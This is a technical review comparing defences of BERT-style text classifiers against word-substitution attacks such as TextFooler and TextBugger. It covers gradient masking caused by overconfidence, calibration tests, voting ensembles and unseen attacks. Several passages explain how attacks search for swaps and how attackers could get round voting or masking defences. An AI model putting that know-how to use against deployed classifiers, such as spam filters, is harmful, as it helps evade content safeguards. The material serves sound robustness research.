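Li and colleagues write that FreeLB++ beat every existing method on IMDB "by a large margin". Its lead over SAFER was 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. With 1,000 texts, a gap of less than about four points could easily be chance, so FreeLB++ is clearly ahead only under TextFooler. It is also more practical, because it classifies each text in one pass and SAFER needs 16.

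One-off augmentation did well on AG News but added less than two points on IMDB under BERT-Attack. The table's figure of 92.3% for RanMASK's clean accuracy on IMDB is doubtful. The success rates of attacks against it imply that it labelled only about 86.5% of the sampled reviews correctly before the attack, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

ASCC and DNE looked much weaker here than in their original papers. The main reason is probably that they no longer had the attacker's synonyms. Li and colleagues tested this on AG News by giving three defences the attacker's synonym set. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. None reached the 51.5% that FreeLB++ achieved without any synonyms.

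### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin thought that two text-classification datasets and defences from before 2021 were too narrow a basis. They used six datasets:

- SST-2 and Movie Review, which consist of single sentences from film reviews
- MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases
- SciTail, which asks whether one sentence follows from another
- SIQA and CommonsenseQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday life

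The benchmark covered BERT, two of its successors (RoBERTa and DeBERTa), and BGE-M3, a newer and larger model that turns texts into vectors for search. It included only defences that need no synonym set and work with any network design, which excluded ASCC, DNE and SAFER.

Wang and Lin attacked the full test sets with TextFooler and TextBugger at TextAttack's default settings. They criticise earlier studies for testing on small samples, but the difference in sample size from the 2021 benchmark is modest for some datasets. The full test sets contain 1,066 snippets for Movie Review and 1,821 sentences for SST-2.

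The rival defences in this benchmark change the training target or the loss instead of searching for perturbations. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct label slightly less than full probability, for example 95% instead of 100%. Flooding-X keeps the training loss near a fixed level above zero so that the model does not become overconfident. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proposed it to avoid the computation needed for the gradient steps in adversarial training.

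The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. The mean gain is an average over all four models and the four datasets in the table, and the training times are multiples of RoBERTa's normal training time on SST-2, MRPC and SIQA:

| Defence | SST-2 | Movie Review | MRPC | SciTail | Mean gain, four models | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59% | 3.94% | 2.32% | 44.45% | – | 1 |
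| PGD | 8.73% | 12.85% | 9.86% | 50.19% | 1.4 points | 4.1–10.2 |
| FreeLB | 8.57% | 6.66% | 11.48% | 47.04% | 1.7 points | 2.2–3.1 |
| TAVAT | 10.71% | 8.26% | 8.70% | 52.21% | 3.0 points | 2.6–4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 11.64% | 5.44% | 7.48% | 49.62% | 0.7 points | 1.1–1.3 |
| Label smoothing | 12.25% | 13.60% | 6.32% | 48.02% | 5.8 points | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54% | 11.07% | 5.97% | 50.80% | 6.2 points | 1.1–1.2 |

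On SST-2, the three adversarial training methods gained between two and four points, though the gains of PGD and FreeLB were barely larger than chance would explain. Both versions of label smoothing improved accuracy under TextFooler for every combination of model and dataset in the table, with almost no extra training time. However, both attacks use the model's confidence scores to choose words, and label smoothing changes those scores, so part of its gain may come from disrupting that choice. The same may be true of training with a raised temperature, which did best overall in the benchmark and left BERT with over 40% accuracy under attack on SST-2.

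The gains varied by method and model. TAVAT improved accuracy under TextFooler in 15 of the 16 combinations, FreeLB in 10 and PGD in 9. The three methods raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 5.3 points, but the averages for RoBERTa and DeBERTa were below one point. PGD lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on Movie Review from 9.94% to 5.35%.

Under TextBugger, BERT's gains on the two film-review datasets were larger, between 3.7 and 12.7 points. On SciTail they were close to zero, and TAVAT's accuracy fell slightly.

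The multiple-choice questions provide little evidence about any of the defences. TextFooler changed fewer than a fifth of the undefended RoBERTa's correct answers, using about 16 queries per question on SIQA and 12 on CommonsenseQA. It probably had few words to replace. The only gain above about one point by an adversarial training method was TAVAT's, from 57.98% to 62.33% on SIQA.

Wang and Lin say that perturbing embeddings tends to make a model overfit to particular attack patterns, but they did not test this explanation. They also describe Flooding-X as consistently weak, but their BERT results do not quite support this. With BERT on SST-2, Flooding-X beat all three adversarial training methods under TextFooler. Its poor average comes from the other models.

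The training times are only a rough guide. Five-step PGD needs just one more backward pass per batch than five-step FreeLB, so it should take about 20% longer, but Wang and Lin's figures imply that it took about two to three times as long. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FreeLB, timed one epoch of five-step training with BERT on SST-2. It took 902 seconds with PGD, 853 with TAVAT and 781 with FreeLB, so the ratio of PGD to FreeLB was much closer to the expected one. Wang and Lin's multiples probably depend on their software as well as on the algorithms.

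Neither benchmark covers generative models. Wang and Lin left them out because these models did worse on clean text. In their tests, Llama 3 8B labelled 76.9% of MRPC pairs correctly without examples, compared with 84.4% for a trained BERT. The reason was weaker for SST-2, where they quote another paper's figure of 98% for ChatGPT-3.5 with five examples, higher than any encoder in their main comparison. Generative models have also improved greatly since then.

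### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The benchmarks differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Li and colleagues | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | News articles and long film reviews | Single sentences, sentence pairs and short questions |
| Models | BERT | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3 |
| Attack settings | Four uniform limits | TextAttack defaults |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 per dataset | Full test sets |
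| Search steps | 30 or 10 for FreeLB++ | 5 |

The benchmarks disagree less about the older methods than their conclusions suggest. Even Li and colleagues, who argue for the approach, called the robustness gains of ordinary adversarial training "very insignificant", although PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT gained 6 to 13 points under TextFooler on AG News and 16 to 19 on IMDB. Their main evidence for adversarial training is FreeLB++, which gained 32 points on AG News and 35 on IMDB.

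#### Number and size of steps

Wang and Lin used five steps of length 0.03, a random start of length at most 0.05 and a norm bound of 1. The longest perturbation this allows is

$$0.05 + 5 \times 0.03 = 0.20$$

The bound of 1 therefore never had any effect. In practice, Wang and Lin ran FreeLB without a bound, like FreeLB++, but with far fewer steps. They took these settings from the defaults in Li and colleagues' software. If Li and colleagues used the same step length for FreeLB++, its 30 steps could reach 0.95, nearly five times as far as Wang and Lin's FreeLB could.

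The benefit that Li and colleagues found from taking up to 30 steps could come from a more thorough search or from longer perturbations. To separate the two, Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained BERT with PGD, varying the number of steps from two to seven while keeping the maximum perturbation length at 0.4. Robustness was best at five or six steps. If the same holds on AG News, most of the benefit of going from five steps to 30 comes from longer perturbations.

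Their analysis of the loss helps to explain why length matters. Suppose that each step $r_t$ is the gradient multiplied by a small step size $\alpha$. Moving by $r_t$ then raises the loss by about $\lVert r_t \rVert^2/\alpha$, and the loss after $k$ steps from the starting point $x_0$ is approximately

$$L(x_0) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \lVert r_t \rVert^2$$

PGD trains on this loss, which combines the loss at the start with a term that grows with each step. With few small steps, the second term is small and training is close to ordinary training. FreeLB averages the losses along the way, so the first step counts in all $k$ of them and the last in only one. The expression becomes

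$$L(x_0) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \frac{k-t+1}{k}\,\lVert r_t \rVert^2$$

If all the steps have the same length, the second term is $(k+1)/2$ times the contribution of one step, compared with $k$ times for PGD. For five steps, these factors are 3 and 5. This fits Zhu, Liu and colleagues' finding that PGD gives more robustness than FreeLB at the same step size but reduces clean accuracy more. The formulas are approximations that hold only for short steps and leave out the scaling of gradients to length 1.

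It is uncertain whether larger perturbations would have improved the results of adversarial training in the 2025 benchmark. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues increased the step size on SST-2, accuracy under attack rose but clean accuracy fell, and training failed to converge when the steps were too large. With steps of 0.04, PGD had 89.1% clean accuracy, compared with 92.3% for ordinary BERT. Li and colleagues saw no such loss of clean accuracy on AG News. Neither team tested FreeLB++ with 30 steps on short sentences, so any advantage it has there is unknown.

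#### Length and kind of text

Longer text could make a model more or less robust. If an attacker replaces the only telling word in a 17-word sentence, the model has little other evidence to use. A long review contains more evidence but also gives the attacker more places to search. Li and colleagues attribute the lower robustness on IMDB to this larger search space.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues give results for four datasets of different lengths. The table shows how many points each method added to BERT's accuracy under TextFooler:

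| Dataset | Average words | PGD | FreeLB | TAVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| QNLI | 37 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| AG News | 40 | 16.7 | 11.8 | 19.2 |
| IMDB | 201 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The SST-2 row supports Wang and Lin's finding that the gains are small on short sentences. But the gains do not rise steadily with text length, since IMDB has the longest texts and some of the smallest gains.

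In the AG News row, the figures for ordinary BERT, PGD and TAVAT almost exactly match those in Yang and colleagues' paper, which credits its figures to Liu and colleagues. They match even in a column labelled BAE in one paper and BERT-Attack in the other. The numbers probably come from the same runs, so they count as one result, and comparing them with the SST-2 figures may mix models from different teams.

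The kind of task could matter more than text length. Many words in a news article point to its topic, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on one adjective. Yang and colleagues' results on DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, fit this explanation: PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.0% to 66.5%. The explanation remains an inference because no experiment has varied the task while holding the other conditions fixed.

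#### Attack settings

TextAttack's documentation warns that a higher success rate may come from a less restrictive search space as well as a better attack. By default, TextFooler does not limit how many words can change, and it skips the sentence-similarity check on many SST-2 sentences because they are too short. Li and colleagues capped changes at 30% of words, so an attacker could change only five words in a 17-word sentence.

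Looser settings probably make short texts harder to defend, but they do not remove the gains everywhere. On AG News, ordinary BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under Li and colleagues' limits and 20.5% under the defaults in the figures Yang and colleagues quote. PGD added 5.7 points under Li and colleagues' limits and 16.7 under the defaults. This comparison is indirect because the two sets of models were trained differently, and neither benchmark attacked the same trained models under both settings.

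Small choices in how an attack is set up can have a large effect on results, even when the attack's name stays the same. On QNLI under TextFooler, Yang and colleagues list gains of 23 points for PGD and 27 for TAVAT, while Zhu, Liu and colleagues found gains of 2.5 and 3.8. The difference may be partly because Zhu, Liu and colleagues let the attacker change only the premise, while Yang and colleagues describe changing only the hypothesis.

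#### Training time and model

Wang and Lin trained every model for four epochs and chose the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy on clean validation texts. Both choices may favour models that have not yet become robust, because Yang and colleagues found that robustness takes many more epochs to develop than clean accuracy.

However, more training probably doesn't fully explain the SST-2 results. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained for ten epochs on a version of the dataset with 67,349 training texts, almost ten times as many as Wang and Lin, and their gains were still below five points.

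The choice of model does not explain the disagreement either. BERT gained more than the newer models in Wang and Lin's tests, but Yang and colleagues reported large gains for RoBERTa. When they trained it on IMDB, its accuracy under default TextFooler rose from 14.5% to 49.4% with PGD and to 66.8% with TAVAT. The BERT figures quoted in the same paper for these methods on IMDB show gains of only two or three points. The same two methods, on the same dataset and under the same named attack, thus produced gains of 2 to 52 points. This range is wider than the gap between the two benchmarks, so training details that papers report only briefly may matter as much as the choice of method.

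Wang and Lin's results are good evidence that five short steps add little protection on short sentences, but weak evidence against adversarial training with longer perturbations or more epochs. The evidence for FreeLB++ comes from the team that designed it and covers one model and two datasets.

### Comparisons published since

No general successor to the two benchmarks seems to have appeared by late 2026. Most newer comparisons come from papers that introduce a defence and test it against earlier ones. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* compares its method with eleven others on BERT under TextFooler, using 1,000 texts per dataset. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses three attacks at TextAttack's default settings. *Defensive Dual Mask* (2026) tests a defence that masks suspicious words when the model is in use, on four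 datasets and against four attacks. *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (Dang and Ma, 2026) moves suspicious embeddings back towards the region where clean texts lie, and reports a new best result on three datasets.

These papers help identify candidate methods but can't establish a ranking, because results often depend on who ran the baseline. Liu and colleagues, who designed Flooding-X, reported that BERT kept 40.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler when trained with Flooding-X and 26.3% when trained with PGD. Yang and colleagues reused those BERT results but ran both methods themselves on RoBERTa, where PGD did better, with 49.4% against 44.8%. On DBpedia, PGD led by 66.5% to 28.6%.

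Papers also define accuracy under attack differently. *S-GBT* (2026), which tests a certified defence on small networks, measures it only on texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier labels 80% of texts correctly before an attack and 40% after it, its accuracy under attack is 40% by Li and colleagues' definition and 50% by the *S-GBT* definition.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* is the closest work to a newer benchmark. It compares several kinds of adversarial training at different strengths, but on search and reward models instead of classifiers, so it can't show whether FreeLB++ would keep its lead on the short texts and newer classifiers in Wang and Lin's benchmark.

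## Testing whether measured robustness is real

High accuracy under attack can mean that a model has few adversarial examples, or that the attack failed to find them. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, in which the model gives the attack no useful signal. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of image classifiers that read voting ballots, points out that many defences passed their first tests because of gradient masking and failed once attackers adapted.

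Most attacks on text classifiers follow small changes in the model's confidence, so a model whose confidence hardly varies can defeat them without being more robust. Raina, Tan and colleagues used this effect in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) to make an undefended classifier look three times as robust without changing any of its predictions.

### How extreme confidence hides adversarial examples

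A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidences that add up to 100%. With two labels, the confidence in "positive" is

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}, \qquad d = l_{\text{positive}} - l_{\text{negative}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two logits and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. The model predicts "positive" whenever $d$ is above zero. Dividing $d$ by a positive $T$ can't change its sign, so the temperature affects the confidence but never the predicted label.

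The invented example used earlier to explain TextFooler shows the effect. The classifier was 96% confident that "this gripping story has superb acting" is positive, and the attack succeeded by swapping in "absorbing" and "super". The table gives the confidence in "positive" at three temperatures:

| Text | Gap $d$ | $T=1$ | $T=0.01$ | $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.18 | 96% | 100% | 50.79% |
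| Without "has" | 2.94 | 95% | 100% | 50.74% |
| Without "gripping" | 1.45 | 81% | 100% | 50.36% |
| Without "superb" | 0.58 | 64% | 100% | 50.14% |
| With "absorbing" and "super" | −0.20 | 45% | 0% | 49.95% |

The model misclassifies the last text at every temperature. At $T=0.01$, however, TextFooler would have difficulty finding it. No deletion lowers the visible confidence, so the attack can't rank "superb" as more important than "has". Replacing "superb" with "super" has no visible effect either, so the attack has no basis for keeping that swap and building on it.

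The signal disappears because of rounding. At $T=0.01$, the confidence without "superb" is about $10^{-25}$ below 100%, but the usual number format for such scores keeps only about seven digits. With exact arithmetic and two labels, a text with a smaller gap would have lower confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature would not change TextFooler's choices. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traced a similar failure to rounding. Its image classifiers reached a confidence of exactly 1, so attacks got gradients of zero. A modified loss function solved the problem.

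Raina and colleagues measured the disruption on film-review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes by comparing how TextFooler ranked the words of each text on a normal model and on an overconfident copy of it. With exact arithmetic the rankings should have been identical, giving a correlation of 1, but the average correlation was 0.29.

### Rescaling an undefended model

For their main experiment, Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes without any defence. They then lowered the temperature, which raised the model's average confidence on clean text from 97.08% to 99.98%. Accuracy rose from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler and from 20.42% to 59.29% under PWWS. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96% because lowering the temperature does not change the model's predictions.

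BERT and RoBERTa behaved the same way. On AG News, rescaling raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%, compared with 44% to 50% for PGD, FreeLB and ASCC.

Making the model underconfident raised accuracy under TextFooler to 59.17% on AG News but had less effect on Rotten Tomatoes, where accuracy was 20.98% at an average confidence of 50.00007%. One reason may be that AG News has four labels. With more than two labels, changing the temperature can change which of two texts has the lower confidence, so it can mislead an attack even without rounding.

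### Two ways to test for masking

Both of Raina and colleagues' tests undo the rescaling on a copy of the model:

1. Choose a new temperature for the copy.
2. Attack the copy and collect the altered texts.
3. Give those texts to the original model and measure its accuracy.

The last step keeps the test fair, because the score belongs to the model that the developer would actually use.

The tests differ in how they choose the temperature. The first, temperature calibration, picks the value that makes the copy's confidence best fit the correct labels of a validation set. It adjusts only this one number and uses only the logits for clean texts, so it adds very little computation to the attack. The second test searches for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. Raina and colleagues ran DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, on the validation set at one temperature after another.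 Their code allows ten search steps in addition to the starting points, so the search can take about 15 full attacks before the real test begins.

Calibration alone removed the overconfident model's apparent robustness, returning its accuracy under TextFooler to the undefended score of 17.82%. Calibration failed on the underconfident model, whose average confidence stayed at 50% and whose accuracy under TextFooler was 21.89%. The second, slower test lowered that accuracy to 17.82% as well. Developers should therefore check that calibration has moved a model's confidence into a normal range, and use the slower test if it hasn't.

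Other shortcuts are less reliable. Platt scaling, a calibration method that can adjust each label separately, left the underconfident model with an apparent accuracy of 70.33%. Reusing adversarial examples from an undefended model also overstated robustness. On one overconfident model, the reused examples left accuracy at 52.47%, while calibration and a new attack reduced it to 18.36%.

An outside attacker could use the same tests against a deployed model, but only if the service returns enough detail to recover the logits. Calibration would be hard to notice because it uses ordinary texts, but the service might detect and block the many similar altered texts sent in the second test.

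### Overconfidence by accident

A developer can cause masking without changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this when they adapted Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), an adversarial training method from image recognition, to text. DDi combines the gradients from several perturbations of each example and scales the result to length 1, a step called gradient normalisation, before updating the model's parameters. The normalisation caused the overconfidence. Without it, DDi's average confidence was 96.98% instead of 99.97%. This step is separate from the scaling that PGD and FreeLB apply to the gradient of the perturbation.

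Adding gradient normalisation to other training methods had the same effect. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes:

| Training | Average confidence | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| PGD | 97.56% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| FreeLB | not given | 19.51% | 19.50% |
| ASCC | 97.50% | 15.13% | 15.10% |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
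| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% |

Without calibration, PGD with gradient normalisation would look like an excellent defence. With calibration, it is no better than ordinary training.

The standard versions of PGD, FreeLB and ASCC pass the test, since calibration barely changes their scores. But they showed little robustness to begin with. Compared with ordinary training, PGD scored 2.1 points higher and FreeLB 1.7 higher, while ASCC scored 2.7 lower. All three gained 3 to 7 points under PWWS and DeepWordBug. On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, all three scored slightly below ordinary training under TextFooler.

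These runs used the same five short steps as Wang and Lin's benchmark, so they provide little evidence about longer perturbations. They suggest, however, that gradient masking is not the main problem with the usual forms of embedding-based training. The measured gains on short sentences are small but probably real.

### Training with a raised temperature

A high temperature during training might remove some adversarial examples, even if a low temperature at test time only hides them. In this defence, Raina and colleagues divide the logits by a large number, such as 200, before computing the training loss. The model has to compensate with much larger logits. To be 95% confident at $T=1$, it needs a gap of about 2.9 between two logits, but at $T=200$ it needs a gap of 589. After training, they set the temperature back to 1.

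A gap of 589 at $T=1$ gives a confidence that rounds to 100%, so the defence also produces the masking that it was meant to avoid. The scores before and after calibration show how much. The undefended model in this table also used gradient normalisation, and all its attack scores are from after calibration:

| | No defence, calibrated | Raised temperature, before calibration | Raised temperature, after calibration |
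|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.56% | 87.55% | 87.55% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 56.62% | 26.83% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 61.01% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 67.20% | 35.18% |
| BAE | 32.40% | 38.87% | 35.83% |

The defence appears to add 38 points under TextFooler, but only 8 remain after calibration. That gain is still larger than those of PGD and FreeLB, and the defence needs no extra search during training. However, the gain is uncertain because the score of 26.83% had a standard deviation of 4.57 points across three runs.

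Raising the temperature also helped when Raina and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. After calibration, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.73% to 24.55% for PGD and from 15.13% to 27.36% for ASCC. Neither combination was clearly better than raising the temperature without adversarial training.

The benefit of raising the temperature depends heavily on the dataset. On three GLUE tasks (CoLA, QNLI and MRPC), the best temperature added roughly 3 to 5 points to accuracy under TextFooler, but picking the best of several temperatures after seeing the results inflates these gains. On the emotion dataset, a temperature of 200 added 5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 7. On the full AG News dataset, every raised temperature made the model less robust, with accuracy under attack falling from 29.46% to 23.50% at $T=20$. When the model was trained on about a tenth of the AG News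 texts, a temperature of 10 or 20 instead added 6 points.

Nobody has fully explained the gain that remains after calibration. Raina and colleagues suggest that larger gaps between the logits put each text further from the point where its label changes. But calibration shrinks every gap by the same factor, so larger gaps alone can't explain the remaining gain. The temperature may also change which texts matter most in training. Normally, texts that the model already labels with confidence have little influence on its parameters. At $T=200$, the training confidence stays near 50% for all texts until the gaps become very large, so easy and hard texts have similar influence for longer.

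### The winners of the 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin included this defence in their benchmark as TTSO, short for training-time temperature scaling optimisation, with a temperature of 10, and added their own variant, TTSO++. Both methods far outperformed the other defences. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 41.63% with TTSO and 43.27% with TTSO++, while no other defence exceeded 15.54%. Neither method slowed training by more than about 10%.

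Their paper describes no calibration step before the attacks. A temperature of 10 is high enough to cause masking, because a confidence of 95% during training becomes 99.99999999998% once the temperature returns to 1, which rounds to 100%.

The results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes allow a fairly direct comparison:

| | No defence | Temperature of 10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin, no calibration described | 9.94% | 47.84% | 37.9 points |
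| Raina and colleagues, calibrated | 18.79% | 23.23% | 4.4 points |

The teams used different training procedures, and Wang and Lin's undefended model had the lower score. A more robust starting point therefore can't explain why their model finished 25 points higher. Its gain is close to the 38 points that Raina and colleagues saw at $T=200$ before calibration, so most of TTSO's lead is probably masking.

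The number of queries also fits this explanation. With RoBERTa on SST-2, accuracy under TextBugger was similar for adversarial label smoothing (52.50%) and TTSO (56.84%), but the attack used an average of 49 queries per text against adversarial label smoothing and 102 against TTSO. When swaps don't lower the model's confidence, the attack discards them and tries others, which could explain the extra queries. A model that was really harder to fool could also require more queries, so this is only weak evidence.

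Wang and Lin instead credit TTSO with counteracting the illusion of robustness that Raina and colleagues described, because it softens the model's predictions. But the softening happens only during training. At the normal temperature the model is more confident than before, and in Raina and colleagues' experiment it clearly showed the illusion until they calibrated it.

TTSO++ adjusts the temperature for each text:

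$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's confidences, which is highest when the model is most uncertain. The paper calls for a lower temperature under uncertainty in one passage, but its formula and a later passage raise it. The direction may make little difference, because with two labels the entropy is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ beat TTSO by 0.2 to 4.1 points under TextFooler on the four main datasets with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The temperature change may not have caused these gains, which could reflect variation between runs. The paper doesn't report that variation, and Raina and colleagues' repeated runs varied by several points.

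Wang and Lin released their code, so other researchers could settle the question by retraining the models, calibrating copies and repeating the attacks. If TTSO's gain shrank to about four points, TTSO might fall behind label smoothing, which added 7.5 points for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, though that gain would need the same test.

The omission also makes later claims hard to compare. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, which has the same first author as the benchmark, introduces a method called PuRe but does not compare it with TTSO or TTSO++. In that paper's tests of BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, PuRe had the best result, with 25.89% accuracy under TextFooler. TTSO scored 35.27% in the 2025 benchmark with the same model, dataset and default attack settings. Taken at face value, the older method is better by about nine points. But if most of TTSO's score comes from masking, PuRe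 could easily be more robust.

### Voting ensembles

SAFER and RanMASK, which classify many altered copies of a text, can hide the signal in another way. They can either average the copies' logits or count each copy's predicted label as a vote and report the share of votes as the confidence.

Suppose an attacker swaps one word, and the confidence of each of 100 copies falls from 95% to 60%. Averaging the confidences would reveal the drop, and the attacker would keep the swap. With voting, all 100 copies still produce the correct label, so the reported confidence stays at 100%. According to Li and colleagues, a typical attack then stops trying to replace that word.

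The choice made a very large difference in their tests on AG News. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, with RanMASK at two settings that hide different shares of the words in each copy:

| Defence | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | – |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Clean accuracy was the same with both methods. With RanMASK, voting helped most where it hid the most information from the attacker. When RanMASK hides only 5% of the words, the copies are almost identical and nearly always vote the same way, so the vote share hardly moves. Voting added 47 points in this case, although averaging showed almost no robustness. When RanMASK hides 90% of the words, the copies disagree more often and the vote share changes more gradually. Voting added only 10 points there.

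There is a reasonable case for counting this as protection. An attacker can only use what a service returns. A vote of 100 to none doesn't show how close the copies were to changing their predictions, and calibration can't recover that information. The attacker has to switch to a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted label and is much harder to carry out. Li and colleagues themselves expect voting to make models considerably harder to attack in practice.

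The opposing argument is that TextFooler is the wrong attack for this defence. Label-only attacks such as TextHoaxer and TextHacker already exist. An attacker with a copy of the model could also replace voting with averaging, search for adversarial examples against that version and try them on the voting version. The two versions should agree on most texts, so many of these examples would probably work. Li and colleagues say it may be unfair to compare voting ensembles with other defences while effective attacks on voting are lacking, and they recommend averaging when researchers want to show that a defence works.

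Their recommendation is sound for comparing defences, because averaging better shows how easily small changes can alter the model's decision. For a service that returns only votes or labels, 31.8% may be too pessimistic for SAFER, since outside attackers would have less information than TextFooler used in that test. But 78.6% is not a safe estimate until the voting version has been tested against a strong label-only attack and examples transferred from the averaging version.

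## Attacks the defence was not trained on

Calibration can reveal that an attack missed adversarial examples, but not how well a defence will work against a different type of attack. Raina and colleagues call an attack unseen if its adversarial examples were not used in training, a definition that covers very different cases. An unseen attack may take its synonyms from another list, search the same synonyms in another way, or make another kind of edit, such as misspelling words instead of replacing them. The texts may also come from another dataset. A defence can work well against one of these changes and badly against another.

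### Another synonym set

In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, SAFER, DNE and ASCC did much better under TextFooler when they had the attacker's synonym set. The same was true under TextBugger. The table gives accuracy under attack on AG News:

| Defence | TextFooler, attacker's set | TextFooler, other set | TextBugger, attacker's set | TextBugger, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
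| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. DNE raised this by 25.8 points when it had the attacker's synonyms, but by 9.6 points when it did not. SAFER and ASCC also lost more than half of their gains without the synonyms. Under TextBugger, undefended BERT kept 23.5% accuracy. Without the attacker's synonyms, ASCC retained about two-thirds of its gain over that baseline, but DNE retained only a quarter.

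Even the lower scores may overstate the defences' robustness, because the attacker's set contained about 70% of the defender's words and 73% of the synonyms for those shared words. If all words have roughly the same number of synonyms, about half of the swaps that the defender trained on (0.70 × 0.73 ≈ 0.51) were also available to the attacker. The sets probably overlap because they have a common origin. Singh and colleagues describe the attacker's counter-fitted vectors as a version of GloVe, the defender's source. An attacker with a specialist word list might share far fewer swaps with the defender.

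Li and colleagues do not report what share of the attacker's synonyms the defender had covered in training, which would be a more useful figure.

However, DNE, trained without the attacker's synonyms, gained 15.2 points against BERT-Attack, more than it gained against TextFooler. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model, so it should be a harder test for these defences than a second synonym list. Some of DNE's protection therefore seems not to depend on particular synonyms.

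### Another search method

Two attacks can use the same synonyms and still find different adversarial examples. TextFooler searches greedily and never revises a swap. GAversary, the genetic attack by Singh and colleagues, keeps a population of altered texts. It picks pairs of promising texts, copies each of their replacements into a new text with a probability of 50%, and then changes another word at random. This lets it find swaps that work only in combination, which a greedy search may miss.

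On film-review snippets, GAversary cut the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6% and A2T to 44.3%. GAversary's filters are also looser, so its search method may not explain the whole gap. Singh and colleagues did not test any defended models.

Morris and colleagues found that switching to a genetic search made little difference by itself against undefended BERT. The search method may matter more for defended models, since random synonyms protected Zhou and colleagues' LSTM far better against a greedy attack than against a genetic one. Li and colleagues' benchmark has no genetic attacks, so it can't show which of its eleven defences would also be much less effective against them.

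A larger search budget can also expose weaknesses that the usual attacks miss. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* allows up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts per step, and warns that smaller budgets make models look more robust than they are. With this budget, every HotFlip attack on the retrievers succeeded, regardless of their training. The best training only raised the average number of edits needed from 16 to 24.

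### Another kind of edit

Raina and colleagues ran a simple test of whether protection against misspellings extends to word substitutions. They used DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, to create adversarial examples from film-review snippets, and added these to DeBERTa's training data. Accuracy under attack changed as follows:

| Attack | Ordinary training | With DeepWordBug examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
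| DeepWordBug (seen) | 20.11% | 37.43% | 17.3 points |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 26.11% | 5.7 points |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 22.36% | 4.5 points |
| BAE | 31.39% | 34.74% | 3.4 points |

The gains against the three unseen attacks averaged about a quarter of the gain against DeepWordBug. PGD, which used no attack's examples, did about as well against these three, with 26.70% under PWWS, 19.92% under TextFooler and 33.65% under BAE. Most of what the model learned from the misspellings was probably specific to misspellings. On short texts, A2T made only small gains against other word-substitution attacks, which shows that protection can transfer poorly even between attacks that make the same kind of edit.

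#### Disguised spam messages

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, held out whole types of attack on purpose. They trained BERT to detect spam text messages, then retrained it with examples of two attacks: extra letters, and invisible characters that change the underlying text but not its appearance. They tested it on 300 spam messages altered in nine ways, and compared it with a BERT model retrained on both the visible and the invisible kinds of attack. The table shows the share of altered spam that each model caught:

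| Alteration | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Full adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letters (seen) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (seen) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Spaces inside words | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
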